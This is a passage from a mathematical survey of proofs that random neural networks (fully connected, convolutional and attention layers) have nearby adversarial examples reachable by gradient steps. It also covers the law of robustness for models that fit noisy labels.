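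We still need to check that enough neurons stay on along the path. Let x₀ have norm √d and take c₁ = 1/5. At x₀, about half of each layer's neurons are on, and at least two fifths receive an input above some small constant. The weight matrices have bounded norms, so when the network's input moves by order √(ln d), the vector of inputs to each layer moves by the same order. For a neuron that started above the constant to switch off, its input must fall by at least that constant, and the squares of these drops sum to at most order ln d across the layer. Only about ln d such neurons can therefore switch off, which leaves more than a fifth of the layer on, provided that the layer is much wider than ln d. The theorem as stated requires only that the last hidden layer grow without bound, but this step uses the stronger condition. The gradient then has norm at least c₂ᵗ throughout a ball of radius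 c₂⁻ᵗ√(ln d). Gradient flow across that distance lowers the output by √(ln d), which is more than its likely value at x₀.

Daniely and Schacham use the assumption of shrinking widths to prove that random matrices are surjective. Let W be a k × m matrix of independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, and fix a unit vector y in the k-dimensional output space. The row yᵀW has m independent Gaussian entries. The squares of even the smallest fifth of them add up to at least a positive constant, except with a probability exponentially small in m. To cover every direction y, the proof repeats this for a number of directions exponential in k. The failure probabilities still sum to almost nothing if k is at most a small enough constant fraction of m. A matrix with more rows than columns cannot be surjective, so the method does not apply to networks whose first layer is wider than the input.

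Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the theorem holds without the shrinking condition, and that a similar result holds for convolutional networks. Bartlett and colleagues later proved most of the first conjecture for networks of constant depth, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the remaining upper limit on width. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial perturbations exist for convolutional networks, but didn't give a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel showed that one gradient step finds them if the activation is smooth and the widths satisfy certain limits.

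### One step is enough in two layers

Bubeck and colleagues studied the network

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

in which the N weight vectors wᵢ have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In place of a continuous path, they take a single step along a straight line.

Their theorem for smooth activations assumes that σ is not constant and that both σ and its derivative σ′ have finite Lipschitz constants. Fix x with norm √d and a failure probability δ. There are constants, which depend only on σ, such that if

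N ≥ C₁ ln³(1/δ) and d ≥ C₂ ln(N/δ) ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ one gradient step of length at most C₃√(ln(1/δ)) flips the sign of the output. The width can therefore be almost exponential in d.

For the ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues reach the same conclusion, with other constants, under the conditions

N ≥ C₁ ln⁶(d) ln(1/δ), d ≥ C₂ ln³(d) ln(1/δ) and d/ln d ≥ C₃ ln⁴(N) ln(1/δ).

These allow widths from a power of ln d up to about exp(d^0.24), and a modified proof would replace 0.24 with any exponent below 1/2. A preprint of the paper required the width N to be at least of order d ln²(d). That left widths near d uncovered, since Daniely and Schacham's theorem needs N to be much smaller than d. The published version covers them with a separate argument for narrow networks.

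The output stays bounded because its N terms largely cancel. Each wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian, and the random signs aᵢ give each term mean zero, so f(x) has variance E[σ(X)²] for a standard Gaussian X. For the ReLU this variance is 1/2, and in a wide network |f(x)| stays below about 1.4 for 95% of weight draws.

The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ.

Here wᵢ appears twice, once in the slope σ′(wᵢ·x) and once as a vector, so the two factors are not independent. The proof splits each wᵢ into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it. The slope depends only on the part along x, which is independent of the perpendicular part because wᵢ is Gaussian. Given the slopes, the perpendicular part of the gradient is a Gaussian vector in d − 1 dimensions, and its squared length is close to the average of σ′(wᵢ·x)² over the neurons. In a ReLU network about half the slopes are 1 and the rest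 are 0, so the gradient norm is about √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. The boundary is therefore within a distance of about 1.4/0.71 ≈ 2 for 95% of weight draws, as for the random linear classifier.

For smooth activations, local linearity follows from the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Along a unit vector v, the curvature of f is

vᵀ∇²f(x)v = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ″(wᵢ·x)(wᵢ·v)².

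Each wᵢ·v has size about 1/√d, so each squared factor is about 1/d. With random signs, the N terms add up to about √N/d, and multiplying by the factor 1/√N gives a curvature of 1/d. This estimate holds for a direction v chosen before the weights. The norm of the Hessian is the largest curvature in any direction, and covering the sphere of directions takes a number of points exponential in d. The largest of that many Gaussians is about √d times their standard deviation, so the norm is about 1/√d. Over a step of length s, the gradient therefore changes by at most about s/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This change is negligible for any step much shorter than the input, and the attack needs only a step of constant length.

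### Counting the neurons that switch

The Hessian cannot be used to bound the change in the gradient, because a ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The gradient stays constant until some neuron i switches on or off, and then it jumps by aᵢwᵢ/√N, so bounding the change requires counting the switches.

When x moves by a displacement u of length 2, perpendicular to x and chosen before the weights, neuron i switches on or off if the random hyperplane where its input is zero separates x from x + u. The angle formula for random hyperplanes gives this a probability of about 2.3% for d = 784. The weight vectors of the neurons that switch have length about 1 and unrelated directions, so the total jump in the gradient has length about √0.023 ≈ 0.15, roughly a fifth of the gradient norm. This fraction is smaller in higher dimensions.

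The attacker chooses the displacement u after seeing the weights, so the proof must cover every displacement in the ball at once. Bubeck and colleagues place a fine grid over the ball, bound the gradient's change at every grid point, and then bound how much the gradient can vary between grid points. The last step is easy with a smooth activation, because the gradient cannot change much over a tiny distance. With a ReLU, a neuron may switch just beside a grid point however fine the grid is, so the ratio of gradient change to distance has no upper limit. Very small scales therefore need a separate argument.

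That argument also relies on counting. Within distance ε of a grid point z, a neuron can switch only if |wᵢ·z| is below about ε, which has probability at most about 2ε. The chance that at least 4d of the N neurons are this close to switching is at most about (2Nε)^(4d). The grid has at most (10R/ε)^(2d) points, where R is the radius of the ball. The product of these two bounds is proportional to ε^(2d), so it is negligible for a fine enough grid. Bubeck and colleagues take ε = R^(−4/3)N^(−4). So with high probability, at most 4d neurons can switch near any grid point. Even for the worst choice of 4d neurons, the resulting jump in the gradient has length of order √((d/N) ln N), which is small when the network is much wider than the input.

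When N is not much larger than d, this bound is too weak, so the proof refines Daniely and Schacham's count instead. At most 2N/ln³(d) neurons receive an input smaller than 1/ln³(d) in absolute value at x. The others switch only if their input changes by at least 1/ln³(d), and because the weight matrix has bounded norm, a short move from x cannot change many inputs that much. At most 300N/ln³(d) neurons therefore switch anywhere in the ball, and the gradient changes by at most 60/ln d.

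As with the robustness guarantees, the constants are far too weak for real images. The proof for smooth activations bounds the step by 64√(ln(1/δ))/κ³, where κ² is the average of σ′(X)². The slopes are at most 1, so κ is too, and with δ = 5% the bound is at least 110, while an MNIST-sized input has norm 28. For wide ReLU networks, the bound on the gradient's change falls below the gradient norm of 0.71 only when d reaches around 10²⁰. In the paper's experiments, a gradient step flipped the output for every sampled input once d and N both exceeded 50, so the looseness is in the proof.

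### One direction for many inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single small vector, added to natural images, causes a trained classifier to mislabel most of them. The vectors also worked well on networks other than the one they were computed for. Random ReLU networks have a counterpart to the first of these findings. Bubeck and colleagues note that their ReLU theorem would still hold if the step went along

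g = (1/√N) Σ aᵢwᵢ

and not along the gradient. The vector g does not depend on x.

The slope of the ReLU is ½ + ½ sign(wᵢ·x), so the gradient splits into g/2, which is the same at every input, and a remainder that varies with x. Both parts have length about ½, and they are nearly perpendicular. A step along g therefore changes the output at a rate of about ½ per unit of length, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, and needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step to change the output by the same amount. The same calculation works for any activation whose slope does not average to zero. For σ(t) = t², the average slope is zero, so the shared part of the gradient disappears.

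The result covers most inputs drawn independently of the weights, by the same use of Markov's inequality as in Daniely and Schacham's corollary. It is weaker than what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed, because an attacker must subtract a multiple of g when the output is positive and add it when the output is negative, so a single fixed vector can flip only the inputs of one class. The model also does not explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two independently drawn networks have nearly perpendicular vectors g, so a perturbation built for one barely changes the output of the other. Transfer between trained networks presumably depends on something they share, such as their data.

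### Widths exponential in the input dimension

Neither of Bubeck and colleagues' theorems covers widths exponential in d. For smooth activations, this limit comes from the grid of points used in the proof. Their bound on how fast the change in gradient can vary between grid points grows like √N, so they set the grid spacing to 1/N. The grid then has about (10NR)^(2d) points, and requiring the bound on the gradient's change to hold at all of them raises it to order √(ln(N)/d), which is no longer small once ln N is comparable to d. They call their estimate between grid points naive and suggest that a more direct argument might remove the restriction.

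They expected the ReLU case to be fundamentally different and closely tied to the Gaussian process limit. If the activation is a Hermite polynomial, that limit is a spherical spin glass, a random function that physicists and probabilists have studied in detail. Known results show that this function is also nearly linear around a typical point, which suggested that adversarial examples persist at any width.

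To apply such results to finite networks, we need to know how quickly the networks approach the infinite-width limit. *Rate of Convergence of Polynomial Networks to Gaussian Processes* (Klukowski, 2021) bounds the typical gap between a ReLU network of width N and its limit by 7N^(−3/(2(2d−1))). For d = 784, this bound falls to 0.1 only at a width of about 10¹⁹²⁷. The true convergence may be much faster, since this is only an upper bound, but the bound is too weak to extend infinite-width results to networks of realistic size.

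The gap mattered because De Palma and colleagues' guarantee holds only at infinite width, so the guarantee and these vulnerability bounds applied to different networks. Montanari and Wu closed the gap by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient's direction, rather than throughout the ball. Their result also applies to Gaussian processes.

### Where training could break the argument

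For a ReLU network of any depth without biases, f(x) = ⟨∇f(x), x⟩. The linear estimate of the relative distance to the boundary, |f(x)| / (‖x‖ · ‖∇f(x)‖), is therefore the absolute cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues show that random weights make the gradient's direction uniform on the sphere, so this absolute cosine is about 1/√d for any fixed x. Almost all of a random network's gradient is therefore orthogonal to x and contributes nothing to the output there. If the network stays locally linear, training can make it robust at x only by turning the gradient toward x.

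The bound on the output depends on the random signs of the output weights. If we keep the first layer of a random ReLU network with 10,000 neurons but set every aᵢ to +1, the terms no longer cancel, and the output at x rises from a typical size of 0.7 to about 40. The output is then nonnegative everywhere, so no perturbation can turn it negative. This network is useless as a classifier, but it shows that a random first layer alone does not make a network fragile. Training chooses the output weights to fit the labels, and typically pushes the outputs at the training inputs away from zero.

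Local linearity depends on the switching neurons having unrelated weight vectors. In the same network, again with random signs and d = 784, a step of length 2 switches about 227 neurons and changes the gradient by 0.15. If training had aligned the vectors aᵢwᵢ of those neurons, the change would be 2.3, more than three times the gradient's length. Training could do this, since feature learning can gather weight vectors around a few directions. The proof would then fail, but the network could still be vulnerable, because the gradient might grow along the path and bring the boundary closer.

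Part of Daniely and Schacham's proof doesn't require random weights. It shows that gradient flow flips the output of any constant-depth ReLU network, trained or not, if its weight matrices are (c₁, c₂)-surjective with bounded norms, enough neurons are clearly on at x, and |f(x)| is at most ‖x‖√(ln(d)/d). This guarantee might not apply to a trained network if its outputs are larger, few of its neurons are on at each input, or its weight matrices nearly collapse some directions.

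All three facts still hold after sufficiently small changes to the weights, even when those changes depend on the training data. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of norm 1, provided each neuron's weight vector moves by at most order 1/√N. The proof does not allow larger movements because, if all N neurons shift the output in the same direction, movements of order 1/√N already add up to a constant change in the output. Larger movements could change the output by more than the bound on |f(x)|.

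## Which widths, depths and architectures the proofs cover

Daniely and Schacham's theorem requires every layer to be much narrower than the one before, and Bubeck's covers only two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues proved a vulnerability bound for fully connected ReLU networks of any constant depth, with widths that can increase or decrease from layer to layer.

### Networks with uneven widths

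Take a network with L hidden layers and no biases, and let N_min and N_max be the smallest and largest of the input dimension d and the layer widths. The theorem requires

N_min ≥ (C₁L ln N_max)^(C₂L) · ln(1/δ),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. For any nonzero input x chosen before the weights, one gradient step then flips the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − δ. The step is at most C₃^L √(ln(1/δ)/d) times as long as the input, and it leaves the output at least as far from zero as it was before. With L fixed, the condition holds for all large d if each width is at most a fixed power of every other, because a power of ln d grows more slowly than any power of d.

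The proof relies on the same three facts as the earlier ones, and most of the work goes into local linearity. Let D_j(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer j that is on at x and a 0 for each that is off. For two inputs x and y,

∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = Σ A_j(x) · [D_j(x) − D_j(y)] · W_j · B_j(y),

where the sum runs over the hidden layers, A_j(x) is the product of the layers above j with the neurons that are on at x, and B_j(y) is the product of the layers below j with those that are on at y. The formula moves from x's pattern of active neurons to y's one layer at a time. In term j, the bracket is zero except at the neurons of layer j that switch on or off between x and y.

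As in Bubeck's proof, a fine grid extends the bound to every y in a ball around x. The number of grid points is exponential in the dimension of the region the grid covers. The ball has d dimensions at the input, but a layer of m neurons maps it to a set with at most m dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues therefore place the grid for term j at the narrowest layer before layer j, which they call the bottleneck. In a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 2,000, 100, 500, 50 and 300 neurons, the bottleneck is the input for the first two hidden layers, the 100-neuron layer for the next two, and the 50-neuron layer for the last.

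With this choice, every layer between the bottleneck and layer j is at least as wide as the bottleneck. The chance that a random layer stretches a given vector far too much is exponentially small in the layer's width, so the failure probabilities over the whole grid add up to almost nothing, provided the proof allows each layer to stretch distances by a factor of order √(L ln N_max). Layer j then resembles the hidden layer of a two-layer network that has the bottleneck as its input. If layer j is not much wider than the bottleneck, Daniely and Schacham's count of the neurons that switch is enough, and if it is much wider, Bubeck's argument applies.

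The allowed stretch multiplies from layer to layer, so the depth L appears in the exponent of the width condition. The proof sets this exponent to 240L. Even if the condition's unspecified constant were 1 and every layer were as wide as the input, the input dimension d would have to reach about 10⁷⁸⁰ for one hidden layer and 10¹⁸⁹⁰ for two.

### Very deep networks and constant outputs

Much of this cost comes from the method of proof, but some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved a converse for networks with L ≥ d³ hidden layers, all of the same width, between (Ld)²⁰ and exp(√L). With probability at least 0.9, every pair of inputs x and y on the unit sphere satisfies

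|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C√(ln d / d).

For large d, the output therefore has the same sign over the whole sphere. Scaling an input by a positive number scales the output of a bias-free ReLU network by the same number, so the sign is the same at every nonzero input and an attacker has no decision boundary to cross.

The cause is that a random ReLU layer pulls inputs together. If two vectors form an angle θ, then after a very wide layer they form an angle θ′ with

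cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

Two perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and about 5 after a hundred. In a deep enough network, the last hidden layer represents all inputs of the same norm almost identically.

Such a network is robust because it puts all inputs in one class, so it can't classify anything. Montanari and Wu point out that the example depends on this imbalance. If a network gives each sign to a substantial share of the sphere, most inputs lie close to a decision boundary by the isoperimetric inequality, however deep the network is. They leave open whether a gradient step would still reach that boundary, since the output of a deep random network is rougher and its gradient may be a poor guide.

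Montanari and Wu describe the constant network as exponentially deep, but d³ layers are enough for the theorem, and far fewer would probably do. In the infinite-width limit, the formula for θ′ implies that any two inputs are at most about 3π/L radians apart after L layers. By Dudley's theorem, the largest difference in output over the unit sphere is then of order √(d ln L)/L, relative to a typical output. This becomes small once L exceeds √d by more than a logarithmic factor. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388 and d³ is about 3 × 10¹⁵. Nobody has determined how the adversarial distance changes with depth between constant depth and the depth at which the output becomes nearly constant.

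### Any width and nearly any activation

Bartlett's theorem still excludes widths exponential in d, because the proof bounds the gradient's change throughout a ball. Montanari and Wu look only at the point that the attack reaches,

x′ = x − s · sign(f(x)) · ∇f(x),

where s is a positive step size. They let the input dimension and all the widths tend to infinity at any rates, with the depth fixed. The activation must be continuous and not constant, with a derivative that is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. If s grows with d, however slowly, the attack succeeds with probability tending to 1, and the perturbation is of order s/√d relative to the input.

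To find the output at x′, they have to deal with the fact that the gradient depends on the same weights as the output. Consider two layers, with f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) and Gaussian output weights aᵢ of variance 1/N. Let gᵢ = wᵢ·x be the input to neuron i. As in Bubeck's proof, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to x is still Gaussian once the gᵢ and the aᵢ are known. Conditioning a second time, on the gradient, shows that after the step neuron i receives

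gᵢ′ = (1 − μ)gᵢ − λaᵢσ′(gᵢ) − γuᵢ,

where the uᵢ are new independent standard Gaussians. The number μ is of order s/d, γ is of order s/√d, and λ is close to s in size, with the sign of f(x).

The middle term shifts each neuron's input by only about s/√N, but every shift pushes the output toward zero, and their total effect on the output is s · E[σ′(X)²] for a standard Gaussian X. In a very wide network, the last term shifts each neuron's input much more, but these shifts are unrelated to the output weights, so their effects on the output cancel.

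Because μ, λ and γ depend on the weights, the proof still needs a bound that holds for all their likely values at once. These values lie in a three-dimensional region, which can be covered by a number of points that does not grow with d or N, so no limit on width is needed. For deeper networks, Montanari and Wu repeat the conditioning layer by layer.

For a fixed step size, the calculation also gives the limiting probability that a gradient step flips the sign of the network's output. In a two-layer ReLU network with an input of norm √d, a step of length t flips the sign with probability P(|Z| < t), where Z is a standard Gaussian. This is 68% for a step of length 1 and 95% for a step of length 2, the same as for the random linear classifier. With another activation σ, the required length is multiplied by √(E[σ(Z)²]/E[σ′(Z)²]), so for σ(x) = x² the steps can be 13% shorter.

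The norm of the input matters when the activation is not a ReLU. Montanari and Wu give the example σ(t) = max(0, t − 1). If the input's norm is far below √d, no neuron receives more than 1, so the output is zero and a small perturbation does not change it.

A second version of the two-layer theorem, for Lipschitz activations, bounds the probability of failure at finite sizes. The bound contains a term proportional to d^(−1/4) + N^(−1/4). With all constants set to 1, this term alone falls below 5% only when d and N both reach about 40 million.

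### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small weight matrices at every position of an image. Suppose the input has n positions with c channels each, so its dimension is d = nc. A colour photograph has three channels, while the hidden layers of an image classifier often have hundreds.

Daniely used a symmetry to prove that such networks have adversarial examples. If the first layer has independent Gaussian weights, its distribution stays the same when the channel vector at every position is rotated by the same c × c rotation matrix. The network's output at a fixed input x therefore has the same distribution as its output at a randomly rotated copy of x. The set of all rotations in c dimensions, SO(c), has an isoperimetric inequality like the sphere's, so if a fixed share of the rotated copies receives each sign, almost every copy is close to one with the opposite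 sign.

It remains to show that both signs are common. With odd activations, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t), this is immediate. Negating the input negates the output, and for even c negation is itself a rotation, so the copies divide equally between the signs. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), a perturbation no longer than

τ‖x‖_sp / √(c − 2)

then changes the sign, unless f(x) is exactly zero. Here ‖x‖_sp is the spectral norm of x written as a c × n matrix, which is at most ‖x‖.

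This result holds at any width and any depth. Depth cannot make these networks constant, because x and −x always receive opposite outputs. The layers after the first can have trained weights, as long as those weights do not depend on the first layer. A random-feature model does not meet this condition, because training fits its output layer to the first layer's features.

The constants are also much better than in the other proofs. For a fully connected network (the case n = 1) with d = 784, the theorem shows that, with 95% probability, there is an adversarial example at a distance of at most 39% of the input's norm. The corresponding distance for the random linear classifier is 7%.

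For images, however, the distance depends on the number of channels c, not on the full input dimension d. It is of order 1/√c relative to the input's norm in the worst case, and of order 1/√(c · min(c, n)) for an input with random entries. With n = 32 × 32 positions and c = 64 channels, the optimal order 1/√d is 0.4%, while Daniely's bound gives 1.6% for a random input and 12.5% in the worst case, before multiplying by τ, which is about 11 for 95% probability. For a photograph with three channels, the bound exceeds the input's norm and is therefore uninformative. Daniely proved a similar result, with an additional logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks of constant depth when the input has the same norm at every position. Neither proof gives an algorithm for finding the perturbation.

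Daniely and Mehalel proved a bound of the optimal order on the size of adversarial perturbations for convolutional networks with smooth activations. If the input's coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. If most coordinates are also well away from zero, the input's norm is of order √d, where d is the input dimension, so the ratio of the perturbation's length to the input's norm is of order 1/√d.

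The main technical step bounds the largest singular value of a random convolutional layer, which is the most the layer can stretch an input. A union bound over a grid on the unit sphere of inputs fails here because the grid needs a number of points exponential in nc. The layer reuses the same few weight matrices everywhere, so it has too little randomness to make the failure probability at each point small enough.

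A Fourier decomposition avoids the problem by writing the input as a sum of waves of different frequencies across the positions. A convolution never mixes frequencies, so the layer splits into about n separate maps, each acting on a space of at most 2c dimensions. The number of points in a grid for one such space is only exponential in c, which is small enough that random weights are likely to keep the stretch bounded at all of them. Adding up the failure probabilities over all frequencies multiplies the total by at most n, which is harmless if the number of channels is at least a constant times ln n. With probability 99%, the stretch is then below a constant that does not depend on the size of the image.

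Daniely and Mehalel's theorem requires constant depth. The number of channels may grow by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next and may not exceed the number of positions. The activation must have a continuous second derivative, which rules out the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. They conjecture that the theorem also holds for the ReLU.

The table lists the vulnerability bounds. Distances are relative to the input's norm and leave out constants.

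| Result | Architecture | Activation | Width | Depth | Distance | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Constant | 1/√d, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected | Smooth, or ReLU | Below exponential in d; for the ReLU, up to about exp(d^0.24) | Two layers | 1/√d | One gradient step |
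| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected | ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | Constant | 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Nearly any | Any, growing with d | Constant | Slightly above 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional first layer, then any layers | Odd | Any | Any | At most 1/√c | None |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ReLU | Above the logarithm of the input dimension | Constant | At most 1/√c, up to logarithms | None |
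| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional | Smooth | Limited growth between layers | Constant | 1/√d | One gradient step |

### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

Bartlett's theorem gives only an upper bound on the adversarial distance, but the lemmas used to prove it also imply a lower bound. If the gradient hardly changes within a ball around x, the output cannot fall much faster than ‖∇f(x)‖ per unit of length there. The boundary is then no closer than about |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, so local linearity protects the network from shorter changes, but it also lets a gradient step of about that length reach the boundary.

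For fixed depth and large d, the adversarial distance behaves like |Z| · ‖x‖/√d, where Z is a standard Gaussian, because the gradient's direction is uniform on the sphere. The same holds for the random linear classifier. A robustness guarantee describes the lower end of this distribution, and a vulnerability bound describes the upper end. The distribution does not depend on depth, so the factor C₃^L in the theorem comes from the method of proof. Depth does affect how large d must be before the network is locally linear.

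The upper and lower bounds on adversarial distance also match in order at widths too large for Bartlett's theorem. For two-layer ReLU networks, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) determined the steepest slope up to a universal constant in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*. When the output at x is about as large as ‖x‖, this slope is of order √d at any width, so the boundary is at least of order ‖x‖/√d away. This bound doesn't have the logarithms in De Palma's guarantee. Dirksen and colleagues give the same order for deeper bias-free networks of constant depth whose width is at least a constant times d. Montanari and Wu's upper bound applies to all of these networks, and to the Gaussian process limit that De Palma and colleagues studied. The relative adversarial distance is therefore of order 1/√d for fully connected ReLU networks of constant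 depth.

De Palma's guarantee allows biases of any size, while the vulnerability bounds in the table are for networks without biases. For example, if we add a random bias with standard deviation 100 to the output of the linear classifier with d = 784, the boundary is usually farther from the input than the input's own norm of 28. The guarantee still holds, but the distance it guarantees is far below the true one.

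For convolutional ReLU networks, De Palma's lower bound is of order 1/√d and Daniely's upper bound is of order 1/√c in the worst case, so they can differ by a factor of up to √n. The gap is smaller with smooth activations, because Daniely and Mehalel's singular-value bound limits the slope of the whole network to a constant. The boundary therefore cannot be much closer to x than the point their attack finds, unless the output at x is very small. Pooling widens the gap, because De Palma's guarantee can fall to order 1/d and no proof shows that pooled networks are that fragile.

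### Residual connections and attention

De Palma's guarantee covers networks with skip connections. None of the vulnerability theorems in the table is stated for these networks, but Daniely's symmetry argument extends to some of them. The argument requires only that negating the input negates the output, and that the first layer's weights are rotationally symmetric and independent of everything after that layer. A residual network with odd activations and no biases meets both requirements if its skip connections start after the first layer.

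The argument also works for a random version of the attention layer used in transformers. This layer takes a set of tokens, each a vector with c coordinates, and replaces each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. The weights are computed by applying a softmax function to products of pairs of tokens. Negating all the tokens leaves these products unchanged and negates the averages. Rotating all the tokens together has the same effect as rotating the layer's Gaussian weight matrices, which does not change their distribution. Daniely's bound therefore applies with dimension c if the remaining layers are odd and independent of the attention layer. For c = 768, as in the language model BERT-Base, an adversarial example exists at a distance of at most 39% of the input's norm with 95% probability. The perturbation changes the token vectors continuously, so the result need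 not correspond to any actual text.

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, studied a different kind of change, in which an attacker alters one token's vector by up to its norm. They measured the largest resulting change in the layer's output, relative to the output's norm. For a random fully connected layer, this relative change is at most of order 1/√n. For a random attention layer, it stays above a constant for any number of tokens, provided that c exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. The attention layer is this sensitive because the altered token can align with many of the others at once, and the softmax then shifts almost all of their attention to it.

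This result is about features and does not determine whether a classifier's output changes sign. For example, in a random linear classifier applied to n tokens of c coordinates each, altering one token by its own length changes the input by 1/√n of its norm, but the most effective such change moves the output by about √(c/n) times its typical size. With 100 tokens of dimension 768, altering one token this way changes the input by 10% and can move the output by about 2.8 times its typical size, which is usually enough to flip the sign.

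## Proofs for random features with a fitted output layer

Training a random-feature model makes its output weights depend on the first layer, so the vulnerability bounds for random networks do not apply. Theorists instead start from the training labels and work out how steep a function must be to fit them.

Below, N is the number of training examples, k is the width (written as N in the earlier formulas) and p is the number of trainable parameters.

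### The law of robustness

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) studied networks that fit random labels. The inputs are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the input. A two-layer network can fit N such labels with about N/d neurons, or roughly one parameter per label. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(N/k). The smallest networks that fit would then have slopes of order √d somewhere, and a network would need about one neuron per example, or Nd parameters, to keep its slope down to a constant.

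One neuron per example is enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so in the network

f(x) = Σ 10 yᵢ ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

neuron i is active only near the training input xᵢ, where it outputs the label yᵢ. The slope on the sphere never exceeds 10.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general lower bound, known as the law of robustness. It covers any model whose output depends smoothly on p parameters of bounded size. Suppose that the labels contain noise of variance ν², and that a function f in the model has a mean squared training error of at most ν² − ε. Then, with high probability over the training data,

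Lip(f) ≥ C (ε/ν) √(Nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, which gives back √(N/k).

The original conjecture allows weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke showed that some limit on the weights is necessary for networks with three or more layers, because three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other piecewise linear activation. The gradient of such a network jumps at each neuron's hyperplane, and jumps on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the network's slopes are at most L, no jump can exceed 2L, so L limits each neuron's effective weight however large the original weights are. This argument does not extend to smooth activations, for which much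 of the conjecture remains open.

### Isoperimetry and the proof

Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that for some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²)

for all t ≥ 0. The output therefore rarely strays from its mean by much more than L/√d. The uniform distribution on the sphere has this property, by the same geometry that makes almost every point lie near any equator. So do high-dimensional Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a cube, and the law also holds for mixtures of such distributions.

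The proof is simplest for random ±1 labels. A function f chosen before the data are drawn has a mean at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, f takes the value +1 at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/2cL²). About half of the N examples have that label, so the probability that f fits them all is at most roughly exp(−Nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

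Training chooses f after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for every function in the model at once. Each of these functions is close to one in a grid of about exp(p) functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. The expected number of grid functions that fit the labels is about exp(p − Nd/L²). This number is tiny unless p is at least of order Nd/L², which is the law of robustness.

For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, Nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that the relevant dimension is smaller, because images fill only a small part of pixel space. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would lower the requirement to between 1 and 10 million parameters. In published experiments with networks trained to resist attacks on MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke describe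 this comparison as highly speculative. It mixes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations and treats a few percent of test error as label noise.

### A necessary condition

The law cannot be improved in general. For any p between about N and Nd, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with p parameters whose Lipschitz constant is of order √(Nd/p). But the law only limits how smooth the best function in a model can be, and training may produce a much steeper one.

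For a random-feature model, p = k, so once k exceeds Nd, the law's lower bound falls below a constant and gives no information about the model.

Recent refinements mostly relax the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops isoperimetry and proves a bound of order √(N/p) for arbitrary bounded inputs, losing the factor √d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows inputs for which Lipschitz functions have exponential rather than Gaussian tails, such as vectors of independent Laplace variables. The full law still holds when p times a logarithm is below about 61N. For larger models the bound weakens to order N√d/p, and Peter constructed an example with far more parameters than training points in which this weaker bound is accurate up to a constant. For a dataset the size of MNIST, the weaker bound becomes uninformative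 at about 1.7 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the original. Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to common classification losses, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes.

All these results concern the smoothest function a model can represent. To learn whether a wide random-feature model is robust, we need to study the function that training selects.

### Infinite width and a sensitivity of √N

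*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) did this for infinitely wide models. A function can have a huge Lipschitz constant because of one tiny region that inputs almost never reach, so Dohmatob used the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the sphere, ignoring the gradient's component along the input. For inputs of norm 1, this is essentially the average sensitivity.

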